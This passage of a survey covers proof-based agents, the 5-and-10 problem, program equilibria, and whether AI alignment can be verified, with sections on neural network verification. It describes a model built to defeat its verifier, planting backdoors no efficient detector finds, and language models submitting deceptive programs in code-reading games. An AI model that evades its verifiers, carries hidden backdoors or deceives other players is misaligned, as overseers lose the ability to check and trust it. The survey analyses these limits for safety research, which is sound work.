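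*Math for AI safety* lists finding an explicit value for the threshold as an open problem. While checking that problem for the survey, the model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026, and Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean.

FairBot could not complete its search by trying every string, even with a low threshold. With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are about 10^1806 strings of 1,000 characters. If someone supplied the proof, FairBot would only have to check it, but the supplier would already have to know the proof.

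### The 5 and 10 problem

An agent that reasons about its own code can also prove something misleading about an action it doesn't take. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It first searches, up to some limit, for a proof of the statement "if I take the 5, I get $5, and if I take the 10, I get $0". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 otherwise.

If there is such a proof within the limit, the agent takes the 5 and gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true. The agent doesn't take the 10, so the second half is also true, because in classical logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the statement has a proof within the limit, it is true. By the bounded form of Löb's theorem, the statement does have a proof within the limit, provided the limit is large enough. The agent finds this proof and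 takes the 5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and the axioms are true. The mistake is to use a classical conditional as a prediction of what would happen if the agent acted differently. An agent that looked for any proof about its payoffs might do better here, since the proof that the $10 note is worth $10 is very short. But its choice could depend on the order in which it found the proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues found the same pattern in a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Once its budget is large enough, DIMCID defects against every program. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had incorrectly claimed in 2022 that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. If DIMCID proves the implication, it defects, and the implication is then true whatever the opponent does, because its premise is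 false. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID can therefore prove it.

One way to prevent this is to add a rule that the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. If the axioms prove only truths, the agent never finds such a proof. It then can't prove that taking the 10 yields $0, because it can also prove from the value of the note that taking the 10 yields $10, and together these would prove that it won't take the 10. The agent must search for proofs that it won't take an action before it searches for any others, with a limit high enough to cover every such derivation. If one of its axioms is false, the rule could make it take its worst option.

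A logical inductor has a related problem, because its prices conditional on an action eventually carry no useful information if it is sure the agent won't take that action. The agent can avoid this by occasionally choosing at random, so that it sees what each action does. This does little harm when the choice is between banknotes, but the dam agent could do serious damage by opening gates at random.

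### Simulation with a random stop

Programs can also predict each other by running each other's code. If each begins by simulating the other, neither finishes, because every simulation starts another one. A program that Caspar Oesterheld described in 2019 avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

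Suppose ε is 0.05 and two copies play. Each copy starts a chain of 20 runs on average, including its own. The last run in the chain cooperates without looking at its opponent's move, the previous run copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both copies therefore always cooperate without having to prove anything.

An opponent can occasionally exploit the program, which cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. With Critch's payoffs, a player that switches from a copy of this program to constant defection gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10 on average, instead of 2. Defecting some of the time also yields less than 2, so neither player gains by changing programs.

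*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, describes how a general version of the program imitates a repeated game by treating the simulated move as the opponent's move in the previous round. That version works badly with three or more players. With three, each run has to simulate two opponents, so at ε = 0.05 it starts 1.9 new runs on average, and the tenth generation would contain about 600 runs. Simulating an opponent also takes at least as long as running it, so simulation doesn't help against an opponent that searches through 10^1806 strings.

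### How far real programs resemble these agents

Current self-improving programs don't rely on proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, discusses coding agents that edit their own code and build on the versions that score highest on software engineering benchmarks. The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop these agents, because they accept changes based on test results. But Wang and colleagues find that a version's benchmark score doesn't match its potential to produce better successors. Test results are therefore an imperfect guide even to future performance, and they don't guarantee safety.

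*Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* argues that Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply to a language model only to the extent that it works as a theorem prover, because a language model isn't a set of axioms and has no well-defined consistency. When a model calls a prover, the theorems apply to what the prover can verify.

Language models can also write programs for games in which the players read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models predict what such programs will do, and let models submit programs over repeated games. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximised the model's own payoff, and some were deceptive. This is evidence that models can use access to code strategically, but cooperation alone isn't evidence that a program uses Löb's argument, because it can also cooperate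 by recognising or simulating its opponent.

Real agents also rarely see each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues modelled partial knowledge with eight programs, including versions of FairBot, CupodBot and DefectBot. Each program receives a signal giving the probability that it faces each of the eight, and cooperates if the probability of facing one it would cooperate with is high enough. Programs that earn more become more common. When the required probability was 80% and the signals reflected how programs behave, mutual defection was the only stable outcome if the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, but every simulated population reached full cooperation if they removed 48%. If programs required certainty, they needed to know exactly which opponent they faced.

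Duclaux and colleagues worked out the programs' moves in this experiment by proving theorems about the programs, without running their proof searches, which are finite but impractical to run. For the pairings that depend on the open question about proof length, they assumed that the proofs do not fit into the budget. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared when the programs had a lot of information about each other, but there was no longer a single threshold. With partial information, FairBot also loses its protection against exploitation, because it may cooperate with a defector that it cannot distinguish from a cooperator.

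## What undecidability theorems and idealised models tell engineers

Several authors have used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can fully verify advanced AI systems. If being aligned means always producing acceptable outputs, then alignment is a property of what a program computes, and Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every AI program whether it is aligned. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) set out this argument and propose a way around it in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

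### A model built to defeat its verifier

Melo and colleagues assume we have a judge, a program that takes an input and an AI model's output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They ask whether a verifier could read any model's code and correctly report whether the model is aligned, meaning that the judge would accept its output on every input. The diagonal argument behind the halting theorem shows that no verifier could. For any proposed verifier, one can write a model M that responds to each input by running the verifier on M's own code. If the verifier reports that M is aligned, M produces an output that the judge rejects. If the verifier reports that M is misaligned, M produces an output that the judge accepts on every input. The verifier is wrong about M in both cases.

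### Arbitrary programs and particular programs

The argument shows that every verifier gets at least one model wrong. There is no single model that every verifier gets wrong, though, just as no program is hard for every halting tester. A second verifier, for example, could run the first one on M's code, see its verdict, and work out what M will do.

M also can't make a sound tool give a wrong answer, because the tool may answer "unknown". The theorem rules out only a verifier that reaches a verdict on every model and is never wrong. People use termination tools even though those don't meet that standard either.

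The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made a similar point about an earlier paper by Alfonseca and co-authors, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. That paper considers a program that runs another program and then does something unsafe if the other program ever finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether such programs are safe could solve the halting problem. The paper adds that a superintelligent system might run any program, so guaranteeing its safety would require predicting arbitrary programs.

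CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) answers that "we are interested in studying particular programs". No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, anyone can verify a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. An example is the 215-state machine for which ZF can't settle whether it halts.

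Independence can still affect a particular program. Suppose the software that controls a chemical plant also searches for a contradiction in ZFC and opens every valve if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the software never opens the valves for this reason, but ZFC can't prove that. An engineer who noticed the search would delete it.

CSER's other suggestion was that designers could build AI systems that don't run arbitrary subroutines. This is less realistic now that coding agents routinely write and run new programs. But an engineer can often prevent an unsafe action without predicting whether a program will attempt it. In Alfonseca and co-authors' example, the operating system could block the unsafe action, and the program would then be safe whether or not its first part ever finished. This works only for actions the engineer can identify and block. CSER accepts that complex programs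 can have unintended consequences even if they are predictable in principle, and calls this "a great potential source of risk".

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues go further than Melo and colleagues in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026). They use the theorems of Gödel and Turing to claim that "perfect alignment of agentic AI systems is mathematically unattainable". But the lack of a general test for a property doesn't imply that nothing has the property. For example, many programs halt, even though no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

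Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues propose relying on a diverse population of AI agents that keep one another in check. In ten ethical debates with 1,029 comments in total, they found that open models changed their opinions much more often than proprietary ones when other participants argued for extreme positions. This is evidence about how easily those models can be swayed, but it has no bearing on whether alignment is decidable.

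### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should build AI systems from verified parts and make sure every system reaches a final state after finitely many steps. In one of their designs, the system runs the judge on each output before releasing it, and replaces any rejected output with one the judge is known to accept. This guarantees acceptable outputs from any model that always halts, without a verifier, as long as the judge always halts too.

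The hard part is then writing the judge. A judge that examines one output at a time might approve each of a thousand small bank transfers that together empty an account. Melo and colleagues recognise a related problem with agents, which call a model repeatedly in a loop. A guarantee about a single call doesn't automatically extend to the whole loop.

They also claim that if a system is certain to halt, its other properties become decidable. That is true if there is a fixed limit on the running time, but it is false if "halts" only means that each run ends eventually. To see why, take any program Q and write a system S that does the following with an input n:

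1. Run Q for n steps.
2. If Q has halted by then, produce a harmful output. Otherwise produce a harmless one.

S halts on every input. But it is harmless on every input only if Q never halts, so a verifier that worked for all systems like S would solve the halting problem.

A fixed limit of N steps removes this problem because a system can read at most N symbols of its input in that time, which leaves only finitely many cases to check. Melo and colleagues suggest enforcing such a limit with a global counter, and also giving the system a utility function that subtracts a growing time penalty from its reward. The penalty is a weaker safeguard because it works only if the system maximises that function, whereas a counter outside the model's control stops the system regardless.

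Even with a limit, checking every possible input is infeasible for most systems. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits, so there are about 10^1888 such images. Melo and colleagues would like systems that people could check in about 2^80 steps, but ten characters of text at 8 bits each have 2^80 possible values. A practical verifier therefore has to cover many inputs with one argument.

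### Systems that rewrite themselves

A system's safety certificate may not apply after the system changes its own code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this makes lasting certification impossible for any truly general system. The paper represents self-modification by a rule Φ that turns a program x into its next version, Φ(x). It proves that under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether Φ(x) has the same safety status as x. One condition is that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

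Gumbau Mezquita wrongly infers from the theorem that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe. Suppose the rule for producing the next version replaces every program with the same unsafe program. The theorem applies to this rule, but only because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe now. If we already know that a program is safe, we also know that its next version won't be.

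For some other rules, whether the successor is safe is undecidable even when the current program is safe. A program is safe if it answers every input. One such rule runs the current program on input 0, reads its answer as a number n, and installs a successor that answers nothing until the nth program in some list halts. The successor is then safe only if the nth program halts, so predicting its safety requires solving the halting problem. No algorithm can make the prediction for every rule, but an engineer can choose a rule for which the prediction is easy.

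A system that installs a new version only after a sound checker has approved it could keep changing forever and stay safe, although Gumbau Mezquita claims that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can have a lasting certificate. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. Here, the checker would reject safe improvements that it could not verify. The checker also has to stay fixed, because an agent that had to approve a replacement for its own checker could run into the Löbian obstacle.

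Gumbau Mezquita also proves that testing can't provide a guarantee. For any schedule of finite test sets, there is a sequence of programs that pass every test at every stage and misbehave on other inputs. This is a good reason not to treat a perfect test score as proof of safety. But the paper extends the conclusion to every verifier that finishes in finite time, on the grounds that such a verifier can inspect only a finite part of a program's behaviour. A ranking function is a counterexample, because a few lines of algebra about a loop's code can show that the loop ends for infinitely many starting values.

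Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor faces the same difficulty, because it must be as general as the system it supervises and therefore needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This would apply to a supervisor that had to predict everything the system might do, but not to one that only checks proofs. For example, the theorem prover ACL2s can check ranking functions proposed by language models, including some that it can't find itself.

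The paper's reply to Melo and colleagues relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can verify any one finite system, but infers that no general method can certify safety across "all possible finite hardware configurations". Engineers rarely need a certificate that broad. They have a particular computer, or a range of computers up to some maximum size, so they have finitely many configurations to check, and the remaining obstacle is the time and computing power this takes.

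### What it costs to verify a neural network

Neural networks show how much computation this can take. A feedforward network passes data through layers of neurons without looping back. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs. In the most common type, the ReLU network, it outputs this sum if positive and 0 otherwise. To verify the network, we check whether any permitted input leads to an unacceptable output.

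The question is still decidable if inputs can be arbitrary fractions, even though there are infinitely many of them. For example, suppose a network with two ReLU neurons receives a number x between 0 and 2. The first neuron outputs x if x is positive, and the second outputs 1 − x if that is positive. Otherwise each outputs 0. The network adds the two outputs. Can the sum ever exceed 2?

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible values of x | Network's answer |
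|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | From 1 to 2 | x, so at most 2 |
| Off | On | Only 0 | 1 |
| Off | Off | None | None |

Four cases cover infinitely many inputs, and the answer is never above 2. The same method works for any ReLU network. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear formula, and a standard algorithm for linear constraints can quickly check whether any input fits that pattern and gives a bad output. But a network with 300 neurons has 2^300 on/off patterns, or about 10^90.

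The problem is NP-complete. An algorithm can quickly check a proposed pattern, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a bad pattern in polynomial time for every network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

Practical verifiers save work by ruling out many patterns at once. Their developers have compared them in a yearly competition since 2020. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks with more than a few million neurons are still a challenge. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 4.7 million hidden neurons in its feedforward layers and reuses all of them for every input token.

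Real computers use numbers with a fixed number of bits, so a neural network running on one has only finitely many possible inputs, but this doesn't make the network easy to verify. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove that verification is still NP-complete when the network comes with a fixed precision.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) had reported a higher complexity, showing that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Alsmann and colleagues explain that the low precision itself doesn't cause the increase. The 2020 result concerns requirements about individual bits of the output when the user specifies the precision separately from the network. The precision can then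 be enormous compared with the length of its description, since seven digits are enough to specify a million bits.

Rounding also means that a proof about exact numbers may not apply to the network people run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of calculating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in the usual double-precision format. The computer can't store 2^53 + 1 exactly, so it rounds the sum down to 2^53 and gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Two machines that add the same neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore produce different outputs.

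Some security questions are harder still. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) compares checking that a network is robust with checking for a backdoor, a hidden flaw planted in the training data. A network fails the robustness check if there is a small change to a given image that alters its answer. It has a backdoor if there is a trigger, such as a sticker, that produces the attacker's chosen answer for every image it appears on. Wurm proves that when the trigger comes from a finite set of patterns, this combination of "there is" and "for every" puts the backdoor problem one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most researchers doubt, no method can answer the backdoor question with only polynomially many robustness checks.

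Uncertainty about the weights also makes verification harder. A stray particle might flip a bit in memory, for example, so an engineer may want to know whether any small change to the weights could make the network unsafe. When the weights are unknown as well as the inputs, the network multiplies unknowns together rather than multiplying unknown inputs by known numbers. Wurm shows that verification is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. This holds even for networks with no ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are known.

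All these problems are decidable, and the results describe only the worst cases, so a particular network may be much easier to analyse. However, someone can create hard cases on purpose. Wurm describes a construction by Goldwasser and co-authors for planting a backdoor that no efficient detector can find, given standard cryptographic assumptions. An engineer could in principle determine whether such a network has a backdoor, but the computation would be intractable.

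### Memory, tools and loops

Undecidability returns when a model can handle unlimited data. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study whether a given transformer encoder, a network that reads a text and classifies it, accepts any text at all. For instance, someone checking a spam filter might want to know whether any message containing all of a certain set of suspicious words would get through.

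For idealised encoders, which read texts of any length and calculate with exact numbers, no algorithm can always decide whether there is a text that a given encoder accepts. Sälzer and colleagues show that an encoder can check whether its input describes a correct solution to a given tiling puzzle. Such an encoder accepts some text exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and no algorithm can decide that for every puzzle. The problem is still undecidable if the number of bits in each calculation grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

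Whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one text is undecidable in general but becomes decidable if the text's length is limited. It also becomes decidable if the encoder uses a fixed number of bits, because the encoder can then distinguish only finitely many positions, so its position codes must eventually repeat. Sälzer and colleagues show, however, that the fixed-bit problem can be so hard that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it, even if P = NP.

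A single transformer with fixed precision can't carry out every computation. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that such a transformer can't even do arithmetic correctly on inputs of unlimited length. A larger system built around the transformer may overcome this limitation. The model can act as the instruction table of a Turing machine, with an external memory as the tape. A loop can then call the model any number of times, with each call taking a limited time.

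*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reviews earlier proofs that neural networks can compute anything a Turing machine can, and notes that many assumed infinitely precise weights. In a 2023 paper, Schuurmans instead gave an ordinary language model an external memory. According to *Position* (2026), the paper showed experimentally that a real model could carry out each step of a universal programming language, but did not prove how a transformer does so. A later system by Schuurmans and co-authors has a fixed context window and can carry out any computation by appending up to two tokens to its text at each step.

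Repeated action has a similar effect on verification. Verifying a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a result that when the network acts repeatedly in an environment, no algorithm can verify every requirement written in a standard language for describing possible futures.

An engineer can make questions about a looping agent decidable by limiting its memory and the number of calls. The number of possible runs may still be enormous. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 1,000 steps has 10^1000 possible sequences of actions. The limits are still useful because they ensure that the agent stops. To rule out harmful actions before then, the engineer needs either a proof that covers many runs together or a way to block those actions.

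### A learning problem that ZFC cannot settle

In 2019, Shai Ben-David and co-authors described a problem in machine learning theory for which ZFC can neither prove nor refute that a successful method exists. An unknown process draws numbers between 0 and 1 from a list of possible values, each with a fixed probability. The learner is given a sample of the draws and has to name a finite set of numbers that will contain, say, 99% of future draws. It only has to succeed with high probability.

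The task would be easy if the process produced whole numbers, because the learner could name every number from 0 up to the largest in the sample. This set misses more than 1% of future draws only if the sample contains nothing from the top 1% or so of the distribution. With a sample of 1,000 draws, the chance of that is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

That rule fails for numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many numbers lie below any positive one. Now suppose that the continuum hypothesis is true. It is then possible to arrange the real numbers in a different order, such that the numbers before any given one can be labelled 1, 2, 3 and so on. This gives the learner a method:

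1. Find the number in the sample that comes last in the new order.
2. Label all the numbers that come before it.
3. Name that last number, and every number with a label up to the highest one in the sample.

The set is finite, and by the same reasoning as before, each of the two cut-offs is unlikely to miss much.

Ben-David and co-authors proved that a working method exists exactly when the size of the set of real numbers is a finite number of steps above that of the whole numbers. The continuum hypothesis puts it one step above. ZFC, if consistent, allows this, but it also allows the gap to be larger than any finite number of steps, in which case no method works.

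The standard reply is that the result depends on an infinite set of possible values. A computer that stores each number in 64 bits can represent at most 2^64 values, so it can treat them as whole numbers and use the simple rule. Ben-David and co-authors also allow the learner to be any mathematical function, even one no algorithm can compute, and nobody has an algorithm that puts the real numbers in the required order. Their result therefore doesn't identify a program that would work if the continuum hypothesis were true and fail if it were false.

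The result matters more to theorists. In yes-or-no classification, a number called the VC dimension determines whether a learner can succeed. Ben-David and co-authors showed that no similar number can do this for the more general kind of problem they studied.

### What logical induction has delivered

Idealised models of good reasoning raise a different question, which is whether engineers can learn anything from a method that nobody can run. Logical induction is a useful test case because its developers described their hopes for it at the start. MIRI's 2016 announcement, *New paper*, calls the algorithm "theoretical rather than practical" and suggests that the criterion behind it captures "some of what we mean by 'good reasoning'" for a reasoner that can't work out every logical consequence.

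Defenders of this kind of work say it clears up confusion about what good reasoning is. In an example from the announcement, MIRI's researchers wanted a reasoner that could learn both logical patterns, such as that exactly one of three statements is always true, and statistical ones, such as that a tenth of the remote digits of pi are 7s. They had a simple algorithm for each task, but the two approaches "seemed quite incompatible". A logical inductor learns both, so the two goals don't conflict. A proof like this can stop researchers from giving up one goal to get the other, even if nobody ever runs the algorithm.

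Critics object that an asymptotic result with no rate of convergence can't guide a design. Suppose a team must choose between two programs that estimate whether software contains a bug, with an hour of computing time for each estimate. Knowing that both programs would satisfy the criterion if they ran forever doesn't help the team choose, because the criterion allows any prices for the first billion days. Later research can't supply a general rate either, because no computable bound on the waiting time exists. For this decision the critics are right, and the team would do better to compare the two programs on a large sample of software with known bugs.

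MIRI says that logical inductors give "some formal backing" to computer scientists' view that the halting problem rarely interferes with reasoning about programs in practice. This claim is weakened because the theorems behind it guarantee nothing by any particular day. The results of the termination competition are therefore much stronger evidence for the same view.

MIRI was also hopeful about several areas of further research, including decision theory. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory of bounded inductive rationality is progress there, but its guarantee again applies only in the long run. Logical induction is a theory of belief and doesn't specify how an agent should evaluate actions it is sure it won't take, which is the difficulty in the 5 and 10 problem.

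Another hope was that logical induction would help AI systems learn what people want. MIRI gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. An AI system that assumed the player could work out every consequence would conclude that the player wanted to lose, whereas a system that modelled the player as a limited reasoner could treat the move as a mistake. This approach is sensible, but to apply it, the system needs to know which mistakes a person of a certain playing strength is likely to make in a few minutes, and a theorem about what reasoners learn in the limit doesn't contain that information.

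MIRI also expected the algorithm to point towards new ensemble methods, which combine many models' predictions. It argued that Solomonoff's theory of prediction, though equally impractical, had already led to ensemble methods that work well. A decade later, the people who most need probabilities for unproved statements mostly get them in other ways, such as the coin-toss model of Antihydra and the heuristic estimators of Christiano and colleagues. The later work that builds most directly on logical induction, such as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's market for bets that nobody can settle, consists of further theorems.

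Engineers can still borrow the idea of looking for trades that profit from inconsistent prices, because this doesn't require running a logical inductor. The team with an hour per estimate could check thousands of forecasts against the forecasts for their negations, without knowing which software has bugs. If the two probabilities don't add up to 1, at least one of them needs to change. But the checks measure only consistency, so a system that answers 50% to every question and its negation passes them all.
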